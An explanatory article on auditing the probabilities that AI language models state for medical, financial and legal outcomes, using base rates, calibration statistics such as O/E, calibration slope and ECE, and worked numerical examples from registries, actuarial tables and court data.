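# Checking AI-stated probabilities against base rates in medicine, finance and law

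## What does it mean to check a stated probability against a base rate?

Artificial intelligence systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots, now tell people how likely they are to have a disease, die in surgery, default on a loan or win an appeal. A *stated probability* is the number a model gives for such an outcome. The model may write it in its answer, or a researcher may read it from the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. A *base rate* is the share of a defined group in which the outcome occurs within a defined period. An auditor checks one against the other by collecting many stated probabilities and comparing them with what happened to the people concerned or, if nobody followed up on those people, with the recorded rate for similar people.

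Suppose a man enters hospital with pneumonia and a model puts his chance of dying there at 30%, but hospital records show that about 3% of comparable patients die. A gap this large is realistic. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) report in *MedJev* that a model's stated risk of death in hospital averaged 31% among patients of whom 2.6% died.

The man goes home alive, but that does not show that the model was wrong. He had a 70% chance of surviving if his risk of death was 30%, and a 97% chance if it was 3%, so his survival fits both estimates and favours the lower one only slightly. If he had died, the 3% estimate would look worse, but three in a hundred such patients do die, and he could have been one of them.

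More patients make it easier to tell which of the two figures is right. If twenty people each have a 30% risk of dying, the chance that all of them survive is 0.7^20, or less than one in a thousand. If the risk is 3%, the chance is 54%. If three of a hundred patients die, the 30% figure is untenable, because at that risk a count that low would occur less than once in a hundred billion tries (assuming patients' outcomes are independent). The stated probabilities don't have to be equal. The auditor can add them up to get the expected number of deaths and compare it with the number that occurred.

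This test doesn't require a "true" probability for the man with pneumonia. The statistician Philip Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, makes the point with weather forecasts. We compare the forecasts with whether it rained, so nobody has to know the real chance of rain, or whether there was one. He treats agreement between the average forecast and the overall frequency as a minimal "sanity check". Failing it shows that the forecaster is doing something wrong, but a poor forecaster can still pass.

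### Where base rates come from

A base rate means nothing until somebody has named the outcome, the period and the group. The group is the *reference class*, and in medicine the figures for it often come from a *registry*, a systematic record of cases and outcomes in a population. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), which pools data from American mammography registries, is one source. Between 2007 and 2013 the radiologists in its data found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 screening examinations. They did not find every cancer: BCSC's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams* put the share they caught at 86.9%, which makes the base rate about 5.9 per 1,000. Ordinary hospital records can serve too. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, drew on 14,164 records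 of cancer patients who had left one hospital alive. Within 90 days 16.1% had died, though the figure ran from 6.5% for breast cancer to 27.4% for cancer of the pancreas. (Under one wording of the prompt, the language model they tested put the risk of death at one half or more for 69% of patients.)

Insurers and pension funds rely on the *actuarial table*, which gives the probability of an event, usually death, at each age. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023 puts an American man's chance of dying within the year at 1.6% at age 65, and a woman's at 1.0%. The base rate depends on the period as much as on the group. A man of 20 has a 0.12% chance of dying within the year, but *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers* (Maleh, Yaw and Bosley, 2026) gives an insured man of that age a 17% chance of dying before normal retirement age, and an insured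 worker of either sex a 24% chance of becoming disabled by then. These long-range figures rest on projections, so checking a model's probability against them means comparing it with a forecast rather than a count.

In law, the nearest equivalent is court statistics. According to the U.S. Courts, federal courts of appeals reversed the lower decision in 7.9% of the appeals they decided on the merits in the year to September 2025. For private civil cases other than prisoners' petitions, the rate was 11.5% nationally, 15.2% in the Fifth Circuit and 7.0% in the Tenth. One court can also distort a national figure. The District of Columbia Circuit reversed in 153 of its 176 criminal appeals that year, and without them the national rate for criminal appeals falls from 7.5% to 5.4%.

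Several base rates therefore apply to a litigant in the Fifth Circuit, as they do to every patient and borrower. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) shows that it also affects audits of risk scores, because unless the scores predict outcomes perfectly, each person belongs to some groups in which the scores match the observed frequencies and to others in which they do not.

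### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid described a forecaster as well calibrated if, over the long run, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other probability. *Discrimination* is how well a model assigns higher numbers to people who go on to have the outcome than to people who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher number than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

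A model can rank cases very well and still be poorly calibrated. Here are ten imaginary patients, ordered by the risk a model states for them.

| Patient | Stated probability of death | Death rate among comparable patients | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | died |
| B | 80% | 40% | died |
| C | 60% | 25% | survived |
| D | 50% | 20% | survived |
| E | 45% | 15% | survived |
| F | 40% | 12% | survived |
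| G | 35% | 10% | survived |
| H | 30% | 8% | survived |
| I | 25% | 6% | survived |
| J | 20% | 4% | survived |

Both patients who died had higher stated probabilities of death than all eight who lived, so the AUROC is 1. Yet every stated probability is higher than the death rate among comparable patients. The stated probabilities add up to 4.75 deaths, the comparison rates add up to 2, and 2 patients died. Ten patients are too few to show from outcomes alone that the model's probabilities are too high, since two or fewer deaths would occur about one time in twenty even if those probabilities were right. A thousand patients with the same pattern would be enough to show it.

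The AUROC does not detect this fault because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that inflates all its probabilities by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. The fault can change who gets treatment. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe in *Calibration* a comparison of two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, using the records of two million British patients. The formulas ranked people almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the older Framingham score. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but the Framingham version overstated risk. If treatment started at a stated risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the Framingham version would select 206.

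The expected calibration error (ECE), a common summary of calibration, is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across bins of cases with similar stated probabilities. Developers seldom publish even this figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

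### How evidence moves a base rate

People differ from the average of their group, and a good model should take account of that. Bayes' rule fixes how far a given piece of evidence should move the number. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the outcome will occur, divided by its probability if the outcome will not occur. In diagnosis, the two cases are that the disease is present and that it is absent. The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account.

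Gigerenzer (2011) teaches the same calculation to doctors in whole numbers. Of 1,000 women who attend breast screening, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive, or about 9%, have cancer. In odds form, the prior odds are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A positive test is about ten times as likely in a woman with cancer (9 in 10) as in a woman without (89 in 990). Multiplying the prior odds by ten gives odds of roughly 1 to 10, which is the same 9%.

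The answer depends heavily on the base rate. In the BCSC data, with about 5.9 cancers per 1,000 examinations, the prior odds are about 1 to 170. Radiologists flagged 86.9% of the cancers and 11.1% of the examinations without cancer, which gives a likelihood ratio of just under 8. After a positive mammogram, the odds are about 1 to 22, a probability of 4.4%. Most of the drop from the teaching example's 9% comes from cancer being rarer in these data, though the test is also a little weaker.

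Doctors often miss this. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* recounts an informal study from 1982 in which David Eddy gave physicians a similar problem. The correct answer was 7.7%, but 95 out of 100 physicians answered between 70% and 80%. Those answers are close to 79%, which is the test's chance of detecting a cancer that is present, not the chance that a patient who tests positive has cancer. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, physicians reached the right figure in 10% of cases when the problem was given as probabilities and in 46% when it was given as counts.

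An auditor can run the rule backwards to find how strong the evidence must be to justify a stated probability that differs from the base rate. For the man with pneumonia, the base rate of 3% gives prior odds of 3 to 97, and the stated 30% gives odds of 30 to 70. Moving from the first to the second takes a likelihood ratio of about 14, so something in his record would have to be about fourteen times as common among patients who die as among patients who live. That is stronger evidence than a positive mammogram provides for cancer.

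### Repeating the base rate and departing from it

A model can pass a calibration check without distinguishing between patients. If a model gave every cancer patient in the data of Zhan and colleagues a 16% risk of death, it would be calibrated, because 16% of those patients died. But it would give the same risk to people with breast cancer and people with pancreatic cancer, whose death rates differ fourfold, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

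Dawid gives a more clear-cut example, in which it rains every second day. One forecaster always says 50%, while another says 0% or 100% and is never wrong. Both are calibrated over all days. Their calibration differs only when someone checks a subset, such as the odd-numbered days. It always rains on those days, so the 50% forecasts are badly off.

A model has to depart from the base rate to be useful for an individual, but departing from it can also make the predictions worse. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports both results for a model that estimates the risk of death in intensive care. The developers tested the model on outside data using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better.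 Giving every patient the observed death rate would have scored 0.105. The model's raw probabilities, which were too high, scored 0.174. After the developers adjusted them with a simple formula fitted on another database, they scored 0.088. The model did have useful information about individual patients, but its inflated probabilities had more than cancelled the benefit. The base rate also had a slight advantage in this comparison, because nobody knows a group's death rate in advance.

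Informed departures from the base rate must also balance out across a group. Suppose one forecaster uses only age and diagnosis, a second adds laboratory results, and both make full and proper use of what they have. Dawid shows that among the people to whom the first forecaster gives 3%, the second forecaster's probabilities will vary but will average 3% in the long run. A 30% for the man with pneumonia may therefore be correct. Ten patients in a hundred could each carry a 30% risk if the other ninety carried almost none. But the model then has to give most of those other patients less than 3%, and a model whose probabilities average 31% where fewer than 3% die has not done so, however much information it has about any one of them.

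## How is a like-for-like comparison set up?

Before comparing a model's stated risks with a base rate, the auditor has to check that both cover the same outcome over the same period, measured from the same starting point, for the same kind of people under the same treatment. If the stated risks average 31% and the death rate is 2.6%, the gap suggests the model is badly wrong only if the two figures match in all these ways.

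### Matching the two figures

The "risk of death" depends on the period it covers. Suppose 1,000 people enter hospital with pneumonia and 30 die there, all within 30 days of admission. Another 30 die after going home but within the same 30 days, and 200 in total die within a year of admission. The risk of death is then 3% in hospital, 6% at 30 days and 20% at one year. A model's estimate of 20% is right for one year but almost seven times the in-hospital risk. The in-hospital figure also depends on when doctors discharge patients. If a hospital moves dying patients to a hospice, its death rate falls even though nobody lives longer.

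Counting from discharge instead of admission changes the group as well as the period, because it excludes the 30 people who died on the ward. Zhan and colleagues followed only cancer patients who had left hospital alive, so their 90-day death rate cannot be used to check a probability that a model gives at admission.

The base rate for the same outcome can vary widely with the choice of patients. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on five sets of intensive-care records. In the four that record death in hospital, between 13.2% and 17.6% of patients died, at least five times the 2.6% in *MedJev*. Data cleaning can also change the base rate. The fifth set records whether sepsis begins within six hours, and the researchers removed 65 stays that had no usable measurements. All 65 had a positive sepsis label, so the base rate fell from 4.19% to 4.03%.

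The predicted outcome can also be a convenient proxy for the one people care about. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used algorithm that predicted patients' health-care costs as a proxy for their need for care. Its cost predictions appeared well calibrated for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

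The prompt should settle all these points. If it asks "What is this patient's risk of death?", the auditor cannot tell which period the answer refers to. A better question is "What is the probability that this patient dies before leaving hospital, given the usual treatment?", which matches the outcome that hospitals record.

### Getting a number out of the model

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, which also tests the number that a patient or customer would see. But models tend to repeat the same few percentages, and patients given the same percentage cannot be ranked against each other. When Jang and colleagues asked two open-weight models about 3,228 intensive-care patients, seven values made up 75% of gpt-oss-120b's answers and 87% of Qwen3-14B's.

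Written percentages can also be far too extreme. In *Depth or Description?* (2026), language models estimated the probability that various animals had various attributes, and wrote exactly 0 or 100 in 89–99% of their answers. In the lowest group of answers, which averaged almost 0, the statement was true 7% of the time. To get a finer answer, an auditor can use the format in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which asks for five estimates with a weight on each, and take their weighted average.

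Another method skips the written number. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the prompt demands a yes or a no, the auditor can read the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them so that they sum to one:

stated probability = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "no" has 0.68, the result is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.68) = 0.15. The other 0.20 belongs to tokens that don't answer the question, and if that share is large, the result means little. Token probabilities are much finer-grained than written ones. In the intensive-care test, gpt-oss-120b produced 1,375 different token probabilities but only 55 different written ones.

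The advantage disappears if the model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning often ends with a conclusion such as "this patient is likely to die", and the answer token then almost always repeats it. After gpt-oss-120b reasoned, the more probable of its two answers had a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient. Token probabilities can be extreme even without written reasoning. In *Depth or Description?*, 94.7% of those from Google's Gemma model were below 0.01 or above 0.99.

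The auditor can also ask the same yes-or-no question many times and use the share of yes answers as the probability. Jang and colleagues found that this ranked patients better than a single written probability only at around 30 samples per patient. That result is about ranking, so it doesn't settle which method is better calibrated. Even 30 samples are few for rare outcomes. If a model answers yes 3% of the time, about 40% of 30-sample batches will contain no yes.

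A more basic problem with counting yes answers is that their share measures how consistently the model gives an answer, which need not match the risk. If a model accurately estimates a patient's risk of death at 30%, it should answer no every time it is asked whether the patient will die, because survival is more likely. The share of yes answers would then be 0%. With ten samples per patient, the expected calibration error was 0.24 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.58 for Qwen3-14B.

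Since these methods can give different numbers for the same patient, a good result with one does not show that the others are reliable. An audit of a chatbot should use the percentage it writes, and an audit of software that reads token probabilities should use those probabilities.

### Wording and coherence

A model's answer may also depend on how the question is worded. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven models 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal rights. The versions of each scenario differed only in whether they gave the chance of success or the matching chance of failure. The recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) changed in 32.4% of cases, almost always to or from "uncertain". Only 0.6% of cases flipped between yes and no. In a further test, putting the probability into a standard format cut the rate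 of changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. The prompts supplied the probability and asked for advice, so the results don't show how far a model's own estimates would move. They are still a good reason to ask each audit question in several wordings and report the spread.

An auditor can find some inconsistencies without any outcome data. The probability that a patient dies and the probability that the patient survives must sum to one. If a model gives 30% for death and 50% for survival, the first answer implies 30 deaths per hundred patients and the second implies 50. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that nothing forces the two answers to agree when they come from separate requests, because each request starts from a fresh context.

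Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured how far a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation were from summing to one. They used 160 items, including 60 medical research questions. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied, and they asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The sum differed from one by an average of 0.064 for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, the average difference was 0.122 with written probabilities and 0.293 with token probabilities. In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation.

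Jev did worse with three options than with two. Its separate probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. An auditor who asked about three competing diagnoses one at a time could therefore overestimate the overall rate of disease, and a single multiple-choice question would avoid that. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) gives an example of another mismatch. Jev gave a probability of 0.83 when asked directly whether a question was about a distance, but the probability calculated from its answers about the broader category and the types within it was 0.71.

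A model can pass these tests and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives every patient a 31% chance of dying and a 69% chance of surviving, its probabilities are coherent because they add up to 100%, even if far fewer than 31% of the patients die.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's stated probabilities match its choices. They gave 200 cases from each of four diagnostic tasks to GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with five repeats. In one conversation, the model gave the probability of disease. In a separate conversation, it saw the same case and chose to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

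If the stated probability captures all the information behind a model's choice, the choice should not help predict the true diagnosis once the probability is known. All 16 pairings of task and model failed this test. Adding the choice reduced the prediction error by 15% on average for Llama and by 5–6% for the other models, though for two of those the true reduction could be zero. Choices should also shift steadily towards diagnosis as the stated probability rises. This pattern was clearly present in 9 of the 16 pairings and clearly absent in one.

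Even after recalibration, the choices contained information that the stated probabilities did not. So if a hospital lets a model decide whom to refer, it has to audit the referrals themselves, even if the stated probabilities closely match the death or disease rate.

### When the model answers in words

Many answers contain no number, only a phrase such as "unlikely" or "high risk". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn eleven such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but generally gave them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

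They also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a new conversation what number that word meant. The average error ran from 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50 would have given an average error of 25, and four of the models did worse.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models put numbers into words. The models received simulated predictions about cancer, severe drug allergy, floods and three less serious subjects. For each prediction, they chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The main score, from 0 to 1, measured whether stronger phrases went with higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, but no model scored above 0.40 on certainty, although GPT-5.4 reached 0.57 when certainty was measured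 differently. All nine models overstated the probability on average when their likelihood phrases were compared with published meanings, but GPT-5.4 did so by only one point.

These two studies imply opposite errors. Readers will take the risk to be lower than the model's estimate if the model attaches a higher number to "unlikely" than people do, and higher if it picks phrases that are too strong for the number. The tasks and most of the models differed, so no single correction applies. Asking for a number is safer. If only words are available, the auditor can group the cases by phrase and count how often the outcome follows each one.

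A label such as "high risk" is easier to check where a guideline defines it. European guidelines sort people by their ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, with thresholds that depend on age. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) compared the percentage each model gave with the category it assigned to the same patient. The percentage and category agreed in 85.7% of GPT-5's outputs but in only 37.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

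### Three audit designs

The most direct audit uses individual records with known outcomes. The auditor gives the model each record as it stood at the time of prediction, then compares the model's probabilities with what happened. With enough records, the auditor can test calibration, ranking and differences between subgroups. Rare outcomes require many records. If one person in 200 has the outcome, 4,000 records contain only about 20 cases.

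The result may not hold at another hospital. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) reports that the accuracy of survival estimates for cancer patients varied across cancer types and institutions. In one patient group, a language model had also extracted the patients' details from doctors' notes, so errors in that group could come from the extraction or the estimate.

An auditor without access to records can write profiles of imaginary people and ask the model for a probability for each. The auditor then uses census data to weight each profile by the share of the population it represents. The weighted average should equal the registry rate, since the registry covers the whole population. The following invented example uses three age bands and the yearly risk of a disease.

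| Age | Share of population | Registry rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–54 | 50% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 55–69 | 30% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 70–84 | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Weighted average | | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Model A's average is 0.5 × 1.0% + 0.3 × 2.0% + 0.2 × 4.0% = 1.9%, nearly twice the registry rate. Model B's average matches the registry rate exactly, even though the model gives the oldest people the lowest risk. Comparing the model with the registry within each age band shows this problem, which the overall average hides.

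If the profiles also mention smoking, the auditor needs the population share of each combination of age and smoking. Multiplying the separate shares for age and smoking gives the wrong weights if smoking is rarer among older people. The census figures also vary. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) compares a million artificial profiles with official Korean statistics by age, sex and province. The size of the mismatch depended on the date of the statistics and on whom they counted. Over 15 months, the official resident figures changed by more than twice the smallest mismatch between those figures and the profiles.

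Comparing smaller areas makes a match by luck less likely. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), researchers built artificial populations from survey answers generated by language models, then compared them with official neighbourhood estimates of insurance coverage and poor health. Populations built from a real health survey were the most accurate overall.

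Census-weighted profiles suit rare outcomes, because the registry already contains the case counts. But since no real patients are involved, they show only whether the model is right on average for each kind of profile, not whether it interprets a particular patient's scan or blood test correctly.

The auditor can also compare the model with a validated risk calculator. Ferreira Santos and colleagues gave 11 models 30 invented patient notes, in Portuguese and in English, and asked for the ten-year risk according to SCORE2, the European calculator for heart disease and stroke. The average error ranged from 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, and most models underestimated the risk. The models extracted the values from the notes almost perfectly, and when the researchers put those values into the real formula, agreement with a panel of cardiologists rose sharply for every model. Most of the error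 therefore came from the calculation and the thresholds, which the models had to recall.

SCORE2 does not apply to people with conditions such as diabetes or existing artery disease, for whom the guidelines assign a category directly. Ten of the 30 notes described such people. Some models also did not calculate a score for people who qualified for one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average error, but it gave a number in only 18 of 40 eligible cases, the fewest of any model. An auditor should report both each model's error and how often it answered.

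The errors were larger for the risk of dying in heart surgery. *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* reports average errors between 5.4 and 16.5 points when models estimated EuroSCORE II, a standard surgical risk score.

A calculator gives an answer for any eligible patient without a ten-year wait for the outcome. But the comparison treats the calculator's answer as correct. A model that copied the Framingham score perfectly would also overstate risk, and a model that made good use of information outside the formula would appear wrong.

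### Faults in the records

Registries can also undercount cases. If one misses a tenth of them, a perfectly calibrated model will seem to overstate risk by 11%. The mammography figures had to be corrected for such an undercount because the radiologists had missed some of the cancers. Late reports and short follow-up also lower the counts for recent periods. For example, a loan issued six months ago has not had a full year to default. The auditor can leave out the most recent period or wait until the count is complete.

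Another event may also make the predicted one impossible. Suppose that over ten years 6% of a group of 80-year-olds develop a certain cancer and 60% die of something else without it. The average risk of getting the cancer in that time is 6%. If a statistician treats those who died as if they had dropped out of the study, the estimate rises to about 9% (assuming steady rates and unrelated causes). The higher figure estimates the risk if nobody died of anything else. Similarly, a borrower who repays a loan early can no longer default on it, and a court will not decide an appeal that has been withdrawn.

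A model may have been trained on public test records, including their outcomes, which would make it look better calibrated on those patients than on new ones. Using records from after the end of the training data avoids this problem. If none are available, the auditor can compare results on public and private records. Li and colleagues did a small check of this kind. Nineteen of their 60 medical questions came from a public test set that Jev's developer might have used, but Jev's lead over Qwen was about the same on those as on the other 41. With only 19 questions, the check could have missed a modest effect.

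Treatment is harder to deal with. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone wants to know the risk without treatment, but many of the patients in the records were treated. If a treatment halves the risk and doctors give it mostly to those who need it most, the records will understate the untreated risk, especially for those patients.

| | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients | All |
|---|---|---|---|
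| Number of patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Risk without treatment | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Treated | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Events among the treated | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Events among the untreated | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Recorded rate | 18% | 9% | 13.5% |

A model that correctly gives the risk without treatment will average 20%, so it will seem to overstate risk by almost half when compared with the recorded 13.5%. The rate among untreated patients, 14% (70 events in 500), is hardly a better comparison because that group excludes most of the high-risk patients.

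Zhang and Coston set out two ways to recover the right figure. The auditor can compare like with like by using the event rate among untreated patients in each risk group, which is 30% for high-risk patients and 10% for low-risk patients. Or the auditor can weight each untreated patient by one divided by that patient's chance of going untreated. One high-risk patient in five went untreated, so each counts five times, and each untreated low-risk patient counts 1.25 times. That gives 30 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 200 events per 1,000, the correct 20%. Both methods require some untreated patients of every kind. They also assume that doctors did not choose whom to treat based on warning signs missing from the records, which the auditor cannot confirm from the records alone.

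Auditors who use a language model to write the analysis should check this step themselves. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models to write code for predicting risk without intervention. In the health-care task, when the prompt gave no hint about the problem, none of the six older models handled it correctly, and the five newer ones did in 2% of their responses. In 40% of the newer models' responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not deal with it. When the prompt named the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of responses were correct.

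## Which statistics reveal probabilities that are too high or too low?

Once the stated probabilities and the outcomes cover the same people over the same period, the simplest test divides the number of events that occurred, O, by the expected number, E, which is the sum of the stated probabilities:

O/E = O / Σpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability stated for person i. An observed-to-expected ratio below 1 means the stated probabilities are too high on average, and a ratio above 1 means they are too low. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists both this ratio and its inverse, E/O, so readers have to check which one a study reports.

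Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 surgical patients an 8% risk of death, and 30 die. The expected number of deaths is 80, so the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is 30/80 = 0.375.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor needs to know how much the count would vary if the probabilities were right. A person with risk p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the count, which gives a z-test:

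z = (O − E) / √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

In the example the variance is 1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 73.6, and its square root is about 8.6, so z is −50/8.6, or about −5.8. If the stated probabilities were right, z would fall between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time, and a value as low as −5.8 would occur less than once in a hundred million tries. The formula assumes independent outcomes. If an infection spreads through a ward, deaths come in clusters and the count varies more than the formula predicts.

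A large z is evidence of an error, but the error may be small. If a model gave a million patients an 8% risk and 79,000 of them died, z would be −3.7, but O/E would be 0.99, a difference too small to matter to doctors. Audits should therefore report O/E with an interval. A count of 30 deaths is compatible with a long-run average of about 20 to 43, so the 95% interval for O/E in the first example is 0.25 to 0.54.

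Neither O/E nor z detects errors that cancel. Suppose the model had instead given 500 patients a 2% risk of death and the other 500 a 14% risk, and that 30 of the first group and 50 of the second died. The expected number of deaths is 10 + 70 = 80, and 80 patients died, so O/E is 1 and z is 0. Yet the stated risk was too low for the first group, in which 6% died, and too high for the second, in which 10% died.

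A variant called Spiegelhalter's z multiplies each person's error by 1 − 2p before adding the errors up (yᵢ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not):

z = Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √Σ(1 − 2pᵢ)²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The weight in Spiegelhalter's z is positive for stated risks below 50% and negative for those above it. If a model states too little risk for people below 50% and too much for people above it, the weighted errors add up instead of cancelling. But in the example every stated risk is well below 50%, so every weight is positive, and z is only 0.8. The auditor needs a different statistic for rare outcomes.

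### The calibration intercept, slope and curve

The usual solution is to fit a line showing how the observed risk changes as the stated probability rises. Statisticians fit it on the scale of log odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(stated probability)

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. To get the calibration intercept, the auditor fixes b at 1 and fits a alone, and the ideal value is 0. The equation is easier to read in terms of odds:

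observed odds = eᵃ × (stated odds)ᵇ

The intercept multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, and the slope raises them to a power. The table shows how often the outcome would occur at four stated probabilities under different errors.

| Error | Stated 5% | Stated 20% | Stated 50% | Stated 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high throughout (a = −1.1, b = 1) | 1.7% | 7.7% | 25% | 57% |
| Too low throughout (a = 1.1, b = 1) | 14% | 43% | 75% | 92% |
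| Too extreme (a = 0, b = 0.5) | 19% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Too timid (a = 0, b = 2) | 0.3% | 5.9% | 50% | 94% |

A calibration curve shows the same thing graphically, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. If the probabilities are too high throughout, the curve lies below the diagonal. If they are too extreme, the curve is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it. It crosses at 50% in the table, but often much lower for a rare outcome. In the example with stated risks of 2% and 14%, the slope is 0.27 and the curve crosses the diagonal at about 9%.

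In that example, the intercept is 0 when b is fixed at 1, because the model predicts the right total number of deaths. If the auditor fits a and b together, a is −1.71. Studies call both numbers the "intercept", so a reader who mistook −1.71 for the overall error would conclude that the model badly overstates risk.

Overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data, typically produces a slope below 1. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the risk of blocked coronary arteries, built from data on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. When others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the stated risks were too high and too extreme. The disease was more common in Innsbruck, at 44%, so one might have expected the stated risks to be too low. An auditor therefore can't infer the direction of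 a model's error just by comparing the base rates of two places.

An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 still don't guarantee a good curve. The stated risks could be too low at both ends and too high in the middle without changing the total or the overall tilt. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend drawing a smooth curve when there are enough data. They treat agreement along the curve as a stricter standard than a correct intercept and slope, and call calibration for every possible combination of patient characteristics "utopic". Multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a chosen collection of groups, is less demanding. Van Calster and colleagues also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which many medical papers still report. It sorts patients into arbitrary risk groups and produces a p-value that doesn't show the kind or size of the error.

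### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead, the average gap across bins of similar stated probabilities. Fuller bins count for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − mean stated probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in the bin and N is the total.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. In the example with stated risks of 2% and 14%, ten equal bins put the two groups of patients in different bins, each with a gap of four percentage points, so the ECE is 0.04. Five equal bins put everyone in the bin from 0 to 20%, where the average stated risk and the death rate are both 8%, so the ECE is 0. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) lists this among the most frequently mentioned drawbacks of ECE and notes that researchers still use the measure widely.

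Sometimes the choice of bins hardly matters. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.063 for Jev and 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol on medical questions, and other ways of binning changed each model's ECE by at most 0.005. Those probabilities were the models' confidence in multiple-choice answers. The choice matters more for rare outcomes, because roughly accurate probabilities fall mostly in the lowest bin or two. Lee and colleagues used fifteen equal-width bins, so their lowest bin runs from 0 to 6.7%, and an auditor who looks only at that bin's average cannot tell whether the model confuses a 1% risk with a 5% risk. Bins with equal numbers of cases make such errors easier to detect, and Lane reports that they also give less biased estimates.

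ECE is also biased upwards in small samples. Chance makes the observed frequency in each bin a little too high or too low, and these deviations don't cancel out because ECE ignores their sign. If a perfectly calibrated model's cases are spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE will average about 0.10 with 100 cases and about 0.01 with 10,000. An ECE of 0.08 from a small study may therefore be due entirely to chance. To check, the auditor can simulate outcomes as if the stated probabilities were right, compute the ECE, and repeat this a thousand times. The study's ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it is well above most of the simulated values.

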